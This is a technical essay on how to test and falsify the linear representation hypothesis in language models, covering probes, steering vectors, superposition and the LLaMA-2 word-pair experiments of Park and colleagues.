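# What evidence would falsify the claim that language models represent concepts linearly

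## What the claim says and when it can be tested

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks, including large language models, encode concepts as directions in the lists of numbers they compute internally. If a model has a direction for "this text is in French", a researcher can detect French by measuring how far those numbers extend along the direction, and can push the model towards French by adding more of that direction to them. Much of the work on interpreting and controlling language models depends on the hypothesis being at least roughly right.

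The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" is recent in its present sense. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) used Google Scholar to count the papers that explicitly use the phrase, and found five up to the end of 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Three of the first five use it to mean something else, including one from 1976 about the idea that people picture numerical samples along a line. The roughly 600 later papers don't all use it in the same sense either, and what would refute the hypothesis depends on which sense is meant.

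### Activations, probes and steering vectors

A language model first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, that is, a list of numbers, often several thousand long. A stack of layers then rewrites these vectors one layer after another, mixing in information from other tokens. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation. The last layer produces the embedding vector, λ(x), which carries whatever the model will use from the preceding text x to choose the next word. The name is unfortunate, since many papers also call the vector a token starts with its embedding. For every word y in its vocabulary the model also stores an unembedding vector, γ(y). To predict the next word it takes the dot product of λ(x) with each γ(y), multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up, and converts the results into probabilities. Park, Choe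 and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write this step as

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)).

The idea that directions carry meaning is older than these models. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" lands near "queen" in the word vectors of an earlier kind of network, as though one fixed vector led from male words to female ones. Researchers now look for such vectors in activations, mostly with two tools. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression they fit to labelled examples to read a concept from an activation. A steering vector is a vector they add to the model's activations as it runs, to change what it writes. A common choice is the mean activation on, say, French texts minus the mean activation on English ones.

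The additive picture behind most recent work comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If features 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths x₁, x₂, …, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is a fixed vector that belongs to one feature. An example modelled on one by Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, makes this concrete. Suppose activations have only two numbers, the feature "cat" has the vector (1, 0) and the feature "happy" has the vector (0.5, 1). A text with cat at strength 3 and happy at strength 2 then has the activation

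3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.5, 1) = (4, 2).

The dot product of the activation with cat's vector is 4 instead of the correct 3, because happy's vector points partly in the same direction. The probe (1, −0.5) recovers the 3. Its dot product is 1 with cat's vector and 0 with happy's, so on (4, 2) it gives 4 − 1 = 3. For happy, the probe (0, 1) gives the correct 2. In general, then, the vector that reads a feature out is different from the vector the feature adds.

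Two dimensions can hold two features without false readings. Let a third feature, "French", have the vector (0, 1). A French text with no cats and no happiness in it has the activation (0, 1), and the happy probe wrongly returns 1. Elhage and colleagues call storing more features than dimensions superposition, and they call the false readings interference. Interference stays tolerable if the vectors are nearly at right angles and few features are present at once. Spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for a great many such vectors. In one of their experiments, a small artificial network had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more of them, with some interference.

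Garg and colleagues proved that linear probes can fail even when the additive picture is true. Let m be the number of features and k the largest number present at once. Older results on compressed sensing show that a non-linear procedure can recover every feature exactly with a number of dimensions proportional to k·log(m/k). Linear probes with a small fixed error need at least about (k²/log k)·log(m/k) dimensions, and k²·log m suffices. Going from 10 simultaneous features to 100 therefore multiplies the non-linear requirement by about 10 and the linear one by roughly 50 to 100, ignoring the change in log(m/k). If a network's number of dimensions falls between the two requirements, it could satisfy the additive picture while some of its linear probes fail.

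Probes and added vectors also respond differently to a change of coordinates. If we double the first number of every activation in the example and the next layer halves it again, the model still computes the same function. Cat's vector becomes (2, 0), but the cat probe has to become (0.5, −0.5) to return 3 from the new activation (8, 2). The angle between the two grows from about 27 degrees to 45. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the general rule that if a matrix A transforms the activations, added vectors transform by A and probes by the inverse transpose of A. Researchers routinely compare the two kinds of vector by their angle, because a computer stores both as lists of the same length. The comparison can be meaningful only relative to a choice of geometry, which researchers should justify.

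### Seven versions of the claim

Park and colleagues found that the linear representation hypothesis can refer to three ideas: a concept is a subspace, a linear probe can measure it, and adding a vector can change it. Yao and colleagues call the hypothesis "a family of claims". The table separates seven of these claims.

| Version | What it claims | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional | A single direction carries the concept | A concept whose values need two or more dimensions |
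| Subspace | The concept occupies a linear subspace of a stated small dimension | Values of the concept that spread over more dimensions than stated |
| Unembedding | Word pairs that differ only in the concept have unembedding differences pointing the same way | "king" to "queen" and "man" to "woman" pointing in clearly different directions |
| Embedding | Contexts that differ only in the concept have embedding differences pointing the same way | Two such pairs of contexts whose differences point in clearly different directions |
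| Measurement | Some linear function of the activation reads out the concept | Every linear function missing the concept by more than the allowed error |
| Intervention | Adding some fixed vector changes the concept and leaves unrelated concepts alone | Every fixed vector either failing to change the concept or disturbing unrelated ones |
| Additive | The activation is a sum of feature vectors, each scaled by its feature's strength | A feature whose vector turns as the feature gets stronger, or as other features join it |

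Park and colleagues meant that a concept is represented as a one-dimensional subspace. A wider version of the claim allows subspaces with more dimensions, but it can be tested only if researchers fix the number of dimensions beforehand. The whole activation space is also a linear subspace, so without a limit no result could falsify the claim.

Refuting some rows would matter much more than refuting others. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah conceded that the definition in the superposition paper he co-wrote conflated two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. Behaving linearly means that features combine by addition and that a stronger feature is a longer vector. In his view, most interpretability work can adapt with little change if some features have several dimensions, but it is "back to the drawing board" if features do not add and scale.

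Evidence for one row does not necessarily support another either. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction governs whether a model refuses a request. They estimated one vector and used it in two experiments. In one, they added the vector to activations at its original length. In the other, they removed the part of each activation that lay along the vector, an operation that does not depend on the vector's length. Both interventions worked. Yao and colleagues object that the two experiments concern different mathematical objects, a displacement with a length and a line without one, so the joint conclusion about "a single direction" is stronger than either result establishes. Their objection does not undermine the result of either experiment.

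### "All features" and "some features"

Each row of the table concerns one concept. How many concepts the claim is supposed to hold for is a separate question, and Smith (2024) named the two usual answers in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*. The weak hypothesis is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, and the strong hypothesis is that all of them are, "or the vast majority".

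The weak hypothesis, that some features are linear, cannot be falsified. One confirmed direction makes it true, and no number of circular, curved or missing representations can make it false, because a defender can always reply that those were not among the features meant. Lee and colleagues reasonably doubt that such a statement should be called a hypothesis at all, yet most papers seem to rely on something like it.

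A single exception would refute the claim that all features are linear. If "linear" means one-dimensional, there are exceptions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues found features that lie on a circle, and changed a model's output predictably by moving its activations around it. But Smith's definition refers to the vast majority of features, so one circular feature is not enough to refute it. Lee and colleagues left out this important qualification when they restated his definition.

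Testing the claim with those words in place would require counting all of a model's features, and nobody knows how many there are. Olah's team had trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions, and found 13 million features in one of Anthropic's models. He estimated that the model had at least a hundred times more, because it knew about small coffee shops and street intersections in San Francisco for which the team had found no feature. The count also depends on how the features are described. Smith imagines a model that represents coloured shapes, with three colours and three shapes. It may have six features, one for each colour and each shape, or a large enough autoencoder may list nine, one for each combination. Without an agreed way to count features, a share of all features has no definite value.

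Smith himself regards the weak hypothesis as well supported and the strong one as probably untrue. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, is blunter and calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. His strong claim is a demanding one, though. He lists five increasingly strict things that "a direction represents this feature" may mean:

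- the feature correlates with position along the direction in some contexts;
- the same direction serves in every context, and even across languages;
- moving further along the direction means more of the feature;
- the directions of different features are at right angles, so that changing one leaves the others alone;
- the whole activation breaks down into independent elementary features.

Braun rejects the idea that every feature meets all of the first four conditions. A feature that meets only the first would still count as linear in many papers.

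### A claim specific enough to fail

Lee and colleagues propose to give up on the general question and to ask about one feature at a time. Their starting point is Karl Popper's requirement that a scientific hypothesis must be open to refutation. A testable claim, they argue, has to name the model M, the location l in it (a layer and, where relevant, a token position), the feature f, the distribution D of texts, a loss ℓ that measures error, and a tolerance ε. Write h(x) for the model's activation at location l on input x, and y(x) for the true value of the feature. The model then represents the feature linearly if there exist a matrix W and a vector b such that

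E_{x∼D} [ ℓ( W h(x) + b, y(x) ) ] ≤ ε.

The inequality means that some linear readout of the activation, plus a constant, predicts the feature with an average error no greater than the tolerance ε. If the loss is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one, the left side is one minus the probe's accuracy, so ε = 0.05 requires an accuracy of at least 95 per cent.

A small invented example shows how the result depends on the feature, the allowed error rate ε, the test data and the layer. The activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for French texts and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 for texts about women and 0 otherwise. The four kinds of text sit at the corners of a square and are equally common. The feature is "French or about a woman, but not both". No straight line separates the two corners where this is true from the two where it is false, and the best linear classifier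 gets three of the four corners right. The claim therefore fails with ε = 0.05 but passes with ε = 0.3. It also passes if the test data happen to contain no French texts about women, because a line can separate the remaining three corners. If a later layer adds the product of the two numbers as a third number, the claim passes at that layer too. It also passes at the original layer if the feature is just "French".

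Real cases vary in the same ways. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, reached 75 per cent accuracy on one test of analogies like "king is to queen as man is to woman", but less than 30 per cent on a larger test. "Gender" has meant the step from "king" to "queen" in one study and biased assumptions about nurses in another. Mathematical results that favour linear structure mostly concern the final layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. The distribution also includes a text's position within a dialogue. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) treats the growing context as a shift in the data that changes which interpretation of a direction is faithful.

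The formula covers what Lee and colleagues call the formation of a representation, the step from the text to the activation. They separate it from use, the step from the activation to the output. A probe may read a feature accurately even if that feature plays no part in what the model writes, so a probe cannot establish use. To establish use, the researcher has to intervene on the activation and check that the output changes as it would if the feature had really changed. The researcher can add a steering vector, for example, or replace the part of the activation that lies in a chosen subspace with the corresponding part from a different text.

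The proposal clearly improves on "some features", but its condition for use sets no tolerance, so two researchers can agree on the outcome of an intervention and disagree about whether it was close enough. It also does not test the one-dimensional version of the claim. Lee and colleagues list the days of the week, which lie on a circle, among the non-linear representations. Yet a linear readout with seven outputs can tell seven points on a circle apart without error, so the days would pass as linear by their own formula.

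A tolerance chosen after the results are in is hardly better than none. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), an interpretability study, fixed its numerical thresholds before the analysis so that a claim that missed one could not be "silently re-scoped to a weaker form". It reports that several of its most useful findings came from failures that the thresholds made impossible to explain away. For claims about use, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) adds that the thing a researcher intervenes on must stay the same across cases and that the effect must be predictable. It finds that many current interpretations fall short.

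### Rivals and baselines

A test result is weak evidence for linear representation if the test is easy to pass. A linear probe with thousands of weights and fewer training examples than weights can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so researchers score probes on fresh data. Even then, a sufficiently flexible probe can score well by learning the task itself from its training examples. John Hewitt and Percy Liang therefore introduced control tasks in 2019. These give each word an arbitrary label, the same one wherever it occurs, and researchers train a second probe to predict the labels. A probe's selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. High accuracy on both mostly shows that the probe can memorise words. Geometric evidence needs the same kind of comparison. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique by Satvik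 Golechha and colleagues, reports that the right angles others had taken as a sign of conceptual structure turn up "even at places they should not".

A better-than-chance result is also not enough to establish linearity. Lee and colleagues discuss two studies that tested the claim statistically. One tested whether linear decoders predict attributes of images, such as an object's size, better than chance. The other tested whether embeddings align with attributes like age and occupation better than they do after a random shuffle. Beating either baseline shows that there is some linear signal, but not that a non-linear account would fit worse, and sometimes one fits better. In 2021, Jennifer White and colleagues found that a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

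So a test should also include a named competitor. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, offer one. Suppose a network has to reverse the sequence 2, 1, 7. If its activation were just the sum of a vector for 2, a vector for 1 and a vector for 7, it would be identical to the activation for 2, 7, 1, and the network could not do the task. One repair is to count "2 in first place" as a concept of its own. With the 20 symbols and six positions of their experiments this gives 120 separate concepts, and for natural language the number becomes hopeless. Their alternative, the tensor product representation, has one vector f for each symbol and one vector r for each position, binds them by multiplying every entry of f with every entry of r, and adds up the results:

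h = f₂ ⊗ r₁ₛₜ + f₁ ⊗ r₂ₙ𝒹 + f₇ ⊗ r₃ᵣ𝒹.

Zhang and McCoy fitted this form to small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences. When they replaced the real activation with the fitted one, the network still produced the right output 99.97 per cent of the time. On simple English sentences, the fit accounted for more than 60 per cent of the variance in the activations of three large language models, which still leaves much unexplained. They could also build working linear probes and word analogies directly from the fitted form. Both hypotheses therefore predict successful probes, so finding one doesn't show which is correct.

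The two accounts differ in their predictions for combinations nobody has observed. If the 120 concepts are unrelated, the vector for "7 in fourth place" can't be predicted from other vectors, whereas under the tensor product, the vectors for 7 and for fourth place determine it. A test on held-out combinations would be more informative than another accurate probe.

Comparisons like this are rare. Lee and colleagues sorted papers by how they use the hypothesis and listed 11 that offer supporting examples, 6 that offer counterexamples, and nearly 40 that assume it to justify using linear probes, sparse autoencoders or steering vectors. The observations in this last group would hold even if the hypothesis were false, but the reason for choosing a linear method is weaker when nobody has tested the hypothesis on the model, layer and feature being studied.

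### What a failed test refutes

Suppose a researcher has specified every part of the claim, along with a baseline and a rival, and the linear readout falls short of the required score. At least one of the test's assumptions is wrong, but not necessarily the hypothesis itself.

A failed test may have looked for the wrong feature. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes did poorly at telling black pieces from white but very well at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's. The test may also have used the wrong direction. Park and colleagues point out that if French texts in the training data were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could pick up maleness too, and would then mislead on other data. This problem is more serious for interventions than for probes. The formula above begins with "there exist", so a refutation has to rule out every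 W and b. For the usual losses, a computer can find the best linear readout of a given dataset, and if that readout clearly fails on plenty of data, the others are nearly ruled out. There is no comparable search over all steering vectors, so when a few vectors fail, only those few are ruled out. Finally, there may be too little data, in which case the fitting may have missed a fair readout that exists.

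Philosophers of science know that measurements rest on background assumptions, and that a scientist can nearly always save a theory by changing one. *"Cause" is Mechanistic Narrative within Scientific Domains* (2025) restates the distinction between auxiliary hypotheses that generate new predictions and those that merely patch an anomaly. The Othello repair was the first kind, because it proposed a definite new feature, "mine or yours", and the new probe could have failed as the old one had.

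Another way to rescue the claim is to redefine the features, which is always possible but by itself predicts nothing. Elhage and colleagues note that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as the features, and that even deliberately non-linear constructions can be seen as linear representations "with more exotic features". In the example with the four corners, a defender could say that the network's real features are "French" and "about a woman", and that "one but not both" was never a feature. The defender may be right, but the reply is convincing only if the features were listed before the probe failed, or if the new list correctly predicts something else, such as the effect of an intervention that no one has yet tried.

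## Testing word pairs in LLaMA-2

The oldest evidence for linear concepts in language comes from word analogies, such as the one between "king" and "queen". In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) concluded from these analogies that each relation between words has its own characteristic offset. The claim looked less general after Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, tested a broader set of 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. Their GloVe model scored 80.4 per cent on a smaller analogy test but 28.5 per cent on the broader one. Different training data cannot explain the drop, because they used the same model for both tests. A second model, which they built from word counts, scored 79 per cent on countries and capitals and 71 per cent on regular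 plurals, but only 3 or 4 per cent on wholes and parts, such as "car" and "engine".

Neither the high scores nor the low ones are strong evidence about whether offsets are parallel, because an analogy score also depends on which words happen to be neighbours. Researchers normally forbid the three words in the question as answers. When Linzen (2016) allowed them, in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, the word nearest to the result of sums like king − man + woman was one of those three in 98 per cent of cases, usually the one in the place of "king". The usual method can also succeed without any offset. For plurals, picking the nearest neighbour of the singular gave the right answer 70 per cent of the time, and moving in the opposite direction from the offset gave it 45 per cent of the time.

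A proper test has to compare the offsets themselves and define what should be parallel to what. In a 2023 talk, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Victor Veitch, who co-wrote the LLaMA-2 study, said he had wanted to know whether the hypothesis was true and soon turned to asking what it means.

### From parallel words to readout and steering

Park and colleagues define a concept as any property of the output that can change while everything else stays the same. They consider only concepts with two values, such as male⇒female, and specify each one by counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". Two concepts are causally separable if all combinations of their values exist. Gender and English⇒French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English⇒French and English⇒Russian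 are not, because they cannot vary independently.

A concept W has an unembedding representation γ̄(W) if every counterfactual pair satisfies

γ(second word) − γ(first word) = a·γ̄(W), with a > 0.

The factor a may differ from pair to pair, so the differences may have any length, but they must all point the same way. The factor must be positive, because otherwise a difference pointing from female to male would also count.

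The link to measurement takes three steps. The model's probability for a word is exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)) divided by a total that is the same for all words. In the ratio of two probabilities the total cancels, and taking the logarithm removes the exponentials:

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)ᵀγ(queen) − λ(x)ᵀγ(king) = λ(x)ᵀ(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = a·λ(x)ᵀγ̄(W).

The left side is the log-odds of "queen" against "king". Only the last equality uses the hypothesis. The earlier equalities hold for every model that computes its output this way, so the log-odds of any two words, even unrelated ones, are a linear function of λ(x). Under the unembedding version of the hypothesis, the same direction also applies to "king" and "queen", "man" and "woman", and "roi" and "reine". A linear readout that works for a single pair is therefore no evidence for that version.

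The embedding version concerns pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,", with embedding vectors λ₀ and λ₁. Such a pair qualifies if the second context makes the female value more probable and, for every concept Z that is causally separable from gender, leaves the probability of Z given the gender unchanged. The concept W has an embedding representation λ̄(W) if λ₁ − λ₀ is a positive multiple of λ̄(W) for every qualifying pair.

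This definition leads to intervention. The two contexts are equally likely to continue in French, given the gender, so they give the same log-odds for "roi" against "king". By the readout formula, those log-odds differ between the contexts by a positive number times (λ₁ − λ₀)ᵀγ̄(Z). That product must be zero, and the same reasoning shows that the product with γ̄(W) must be positive:

λ̄(W)ᵀγ̄(W) > 0 and λ̄(W)ᵀγ̄(Z) = 0.

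Adding c·λ̄(W) to the embedding vector of another context raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" in proportion to c and does not change the log-odds of "roi" against "king". Because the log-odds are linear in λ(x), the result for the original pair of contexts extends to every context and every c.

### A readout direction that steers badly

The two conditions on λ̄(W) also show what goes wrong when a researcher steers with a readout direction. Suppose vectors have two dimensions, gender has the unembedding direction (1, 0), and English⇒French has (1, 1). The unembedding vectors could then be (0, 0) for king, (1, 0) for queen, (1, 1) for roi and (2, 1) for reine. Both concepts satisfy the unembedding version exactly, since queen − king equals reine − roi, and roi − king equals reine − queen.

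A steering vector for gender must have a dot product of zero with (1, 1) and a positive one with (1, 0). Only positive multiples of (1, −1) meet both conditions. Adding the readout direction (1, 0) instead would raise the log-odds of French by exactly as much as those of female. Starting from a context with λ(x) = (0, 0), where all four words are equally likely, the probabilities change as follows (in per cent, rounded):

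| Added vector | king | queen | roi | reine | Female in all | French in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| (1, 0) | 7 | 20 | 20 | 53 | 73 | 73 |
| (1, −1) | 13 | 37 | 13 | 37 | 73 | 50 |

A researcher who added the vector (1, 0) and saw the model's output drift into French would be wrong to conclude that gender has no linear representation.

A clean steering vector may also fail to exist. If the toy model has a third concept, capitalisation, with the unembedding direction (0, 1), the steering vector for gender must have a dot product of zero with both (1, 1) and (0, 1). Only (0, 0) meets this requirement, and adding it changes nothing. In general, gender has a clean steering vector only if its readout direction is not a weighted sum of the readout directions of the concepts it has to leave alone. A model with many more concepts than dimensions may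 well violate this condition. The intervention version would then be false even if the model's word differences were perfectly parallel and its readouts perfect. This is consistent with Park and colleagues' theorem on intervention, which assumes that λ̄(W) exists.

### Twenty-seven concepts

Park and colleagues tested their definitions on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and vectors with 4,096 dimensions. Of the 27 concepts they used, 22 came from Gladkova and colleagues' analogy set, including verb endings, plurals, gender, and country⇒capital. Four were pairs of languages, and the last was frequent⇒infrequent, with word pairs like "bad" and "terrible". Each concept had between 4 and 63 word pairs, with the fewest for the concept that pairs "he" with "his" and the most for plurals.

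The researchers' main test was a leave-one-out comparison. For gender, they had 11 word pairs. They set one pair aside, averaged the differences of the other ten to estimate the gender direction, and measured how far the held-out pair's difference extended along it. They repeated this for each pair and compared the results with those for 100,000 random word pairs. They had to leave the pair out because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, the average of a few differences points partly towards each of them even if they have nothing in common.

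If gender had no common direction, its 11 results would have looked like those of the random pairs. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the results were clearly larger than those of the random pairs. The exception was thing⇒part, with 13 pairs such as "bus" and "seats", which doesn't appear to have a linear representation, so the unembedding version failed for this concept in LLaMA-2. This isn't very surprising, given how badly wholes and parts had already done in the analogy tests. One could object that thing⇒part was never a concept in the required sense, since a bus has wheels and a driver as well as seats, and nothing determines which part belongs in the pair. The objection is reasonable, but it also weakens the evidence from the other 26 concepts unless one can tell in advance which relations count as concepts.

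The random pairs are also a weak baseline. *Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) shows that differences can line up merely because two classes of words lie in different regions. For example, if France is at (0, 1), China at (0, −1), Paris at (10, −1) and Beijing at (10, 1), the differences France→Paris and China→Beijing are (10, −2) and (10, 2). Their cosine similarity is 0.92, close to the maximum of 1. Yet the wrong pairs, France→Beijing and China→Paris, both have the difference (10, 0), so their cosine similarity is exactly 1. The common direction separates countries from capitals without matching each capital to its country.

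Fournier and colleagues therefore compare the true pairs with shuffled pairs from the same relation. They measure how well the similarities distinguish the two sets, using the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 means no difference and 1 means perfect separation. Several standard sets of word vectors pass this stricter test, so the older claim about offsets was at least partly right. Park and colleagues made no such comparison for LLaMA-2. This omission matters more for country⇒capital than for English⇒French. A direction that separates French words from English ones is most of what one wants for English⇒French, but a direction that only separates capitals from countries would not capture which capital belongs to which country.

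Newer models give similar results for languages. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) repeated the leave-one-out test on Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with all 28 pairings of eight European languages. They report that most pairings align clearly with their estimated directions, and that closely related languages, such as Dutch and Swedish, align less well but still better than random pairs. They again used random words as the baseline, so the problem with class separation remains.

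### Reading French and Spanish

The measurement experiment used the French⇒Spanish direction, which Park and colleagues had estimated from 35 word pairs such as "année" and "año". They took 218 passages from French Wikipedia and 214 from Spanish Wikipedia, then computed the dot product of each passage's embedding vector with this direction. As the theory predicts, the values were negative for French and positive for Spanish. The male⇒female direction did not separate the two languages.

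At first sight this is a demanding test, because nobody had trained the direction on these passages. But the readout formula makes the result nearly inevitable. Park and colleagues estimated the direction as the average of the word differences, scaled to a standard length. Before scaling,

λ(x)ᵀ(average difference) = average over the 35 pairs of log [P(Spanish word | x) / P(French word | x)].

The equation holds whether or not the differences are parallel. Even if they pointed in 35 unrelated directions, the dot product would still be positive for Spanish passages as long as the model assigns Spanish words a higher probability than French ones after Spanish text, which any competent multilingual model does. A failure would mostly have shown that LLaMA-2 doesn't favor words in the language of the passage.

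One test that could refute the unembedding version is to estimate the direction from some of the pairs and use it to predict the log-odds of the other pairs in each passage. If the differences are parallel, whenever a passage makes "año" more likely than "année", it must also make every other Spanish word more likely than its French counterpart, and the ratios between the pairs' log-odds must be the same in every passage.

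### "Long live the"

Park and colleagues needed embedding representations for the intervention experiment. They computed the steering vectors from the unembedding directions using the causal inner product, a way of measuring angles under which causally separable concepts are orthogonal. They did not test the embedding version directly because pairs of prompts that differ in exactly one concept are hard to find.

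They then collected 15 prompts after which LLaMA-2's most probable next word is "king", such as "Long live the", and added each steering vector to the embedding vector, scaled by a factor between 0 and 0.4. They measured the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and of "King" against "king". The gender vector raised only the log-odds of "queen", the capitalisation vector raised only those of "King", and the French⇒Spanish vector changed neither. If the gender vector had also changed the log-odds of "King", the claim that it doesn't affect causally separable concepts would have been false for this vector and this pair of concepts.

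Adding c·λ̄(W) changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by c·λ̄(W)ᵀ(γ(queen) − γ(king)). This expression does not contain λ(x), so the shift is the same for every prompt, and testing 15 prompts gives no more evidence about it than testing one. With the steering vector that Park and colleagues chose, the shift is c times the quantity they had measured in the leave-one-out comparison, except that no pair is left out. The success on the target concept therefore repeats the earlier result in another form, and only the absence of an effect on the other concept is new.

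Park and colleagues also list the five most probable next words for "Long live the". Without steering, "king" comes first. "Queen" comes first at c = 0.1 and "queen" at 0.2, and from 0.3 on "king" is no longer among the five. Adding one vector changes the output impressively, but the list also contains two small violations of the exact theory.

The first violation appears before any steering. LLaMA-2 ranks "king" above "King", but "Queen" above "queen". If capitalisation had exactly one unembedding direction, the log-odds of the capital letter would be a positive number times the same dot product for both pairs, so they would have the same sign, but their signs are opposite. The second violation is that "queen" overtakes "Queen" between c = 0.1 and c = 0.2, although a pure gender vector should leave the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. The list gives ranks but not probabilities, so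 both violations may be slight. Park and colleagues expected the theory to hold only approximately, but did not say how closely. Their results refute the definition as written in the case of capitalisation, and support a looser one.

The effect is less consistent for the other two prompts with such lists. After "The prince matured and eventually became the", the top token at c = 0.2 is "em", a fragment of words like "emperor", and "queen" replaces it at 0.3. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top word at the largest factors is "woman", with "queen" second. Park and colleagues note that the words still reflect the concept. But the vector pushes the model towards female words in general, and which one ranks first depends on the prompt.

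Changing the log-odds also gives much less than control over the text a model writes. In their three newer models, Marinov and colleagues found that added vectors shifted the log-odds for many concepts but had only a limited effect on the language of the generated text. The theorem covers only the choice between given words at a single step, and a vector can raise the odds of a Spanish word considerably without making it the most probable of 32,000 tokens.

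### Single tokens, two values, one layer

The method requires words that are single tokens. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the word has no unembedding vector and cannot be used in a pair. Filtering out such words left 5 of the original 50 pairs for "able" and "unable". Park and colleagues had no such remedy for tokens with several uses. The French word "est" is also a piece of "estuary" and "estrogen", and the token has the same unembedding vector in all three. The monarchy prompt probably gives another example. Before any steering, "her" is already among the five most probable continuations of "the ruler is usually a", presumably as the beginning of "hereditary". Adding the gender vector at c = 0.2 moves it to first place.

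The concepts must have two values, and a single output word must show which value applies. Gender and tense meet these conditions, but the features that interest many researchers most do not. Lee and colleagues give the example of the Golden Gate Bridge feature that Anthropic found in one of its models. The bridge has no opposite to pair it with. Similarly, a single word cannot show whether a model is being honest. The 27 results neither support nor undermine claims about features like these.

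The most serious limit is that the theorems cover only the final layer. Each step of the derivations depends on the model computing probabilities directly from the dot products of λ(x) with the unembedding vectors. An activation in the middle of the network must still pass through many nonlinear layers, so its dot product with γ(queen) − γ(king) is not a log-odds, and adding a vector to it can have different effects in different contexts. Park and colleagues say that they do not address intermediate layers.

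Yet experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in those layers. In one study that Lee and colleagues cite, by Isha Agarwal and colleagues, six features including truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy were easiest to read and to steer at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. Researchers who cite Park and colleagues' theorems to justify a probe or a steering vector there are relying on a proof about a different part of the network. Likewise, a concept whose word pairs fail at the final layer, like thing⇒part, could still have a good linear readout at layer 15. Lee and colleagues say it is an open problem why linear structure is clearest in layers the theory doesn't cover.

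### What theories of training predict

If training favours parallel differences, a theory of training should predict how parallel they become. Such a theory can be wrong even when the phenomenon it explains is real. For example, one earlier theory derived word analogies from paraphrase relations between the four words, but *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (Fournier and Dunbar, 2021) showed that those relations do not hold in practice.

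*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) studies a simplified model of next-word prediction in which contexts and words both reflect hidden two-valued concepts. It proves that, on one part of the training problem, gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of a network's weights) makes all differences for a concept parallel in the limit. Under further assumptions about the starting point, gradient descent also aligns the unembedding differences with the embedding differences. The second prediction is more useful for testing because it implies that readout and steering directions should coincide, unlike in the toy example with (1, 0) and (1, −1).

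In simulations with three to seven concepts, Jiang and colleagues found average cosines between the two kinds of difference of 0.97 to 0.99. In LLaMA-2, they compared sentences and their translations with the word pairs from Park and colleagues' study. The French–Spanish sentence difference aligned better with related word differences than with unrelated ones, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations. This result supports the ranking that the theory predicts but counts against its limiting value of 1, although Jiang and colleagues regard it as strong support. One reason they offer for the low values is that abstract concepts may not lie in a one-dimensional space. That explanation would be consistent with their theory of training but would contradict the one-dimensional version of the hypothesis.

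A newer theory does not expect perfect alignment in the first place. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solved the training of a small linear network exactly. Its data have two concepts, shape and colour, and the quantity of interest is the cosine between the square–circle difference among red objects and the same difference among blue ones. At the end of training,

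cosine = (1 − r) / (1 + r), with r = √(ν₁ν₂).

ν₁ measures how much the inputs depend on the particular combination of shape and colour compared with shape alone, and ν₂ measures the same for the training targets. If either is zero, the differences become exactly parallel. If both are a quarter, the cosine ends at 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. An imperfect cosine therefore reflects the data and doesn't show that training stopped too early.

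The theory also predicts how a probe's error rate depends on the cosine. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to tell squares from circles using only red objects, then uses it on blue ones. Under mild assumptions, its error rate depends on the cosine multiplied by a ratio that measures how well separated the blue squares and circles are. If the ratio is 2, the probe misclassifies about 2 per cent of blue objects when the cosine is 1, about 12 per cent when it is 0.6, and half when it is 0. A researcher could measure the cosine, predict the error on the new data and then check it, which is a stricter test than checking whether word pairs do better than random ones.

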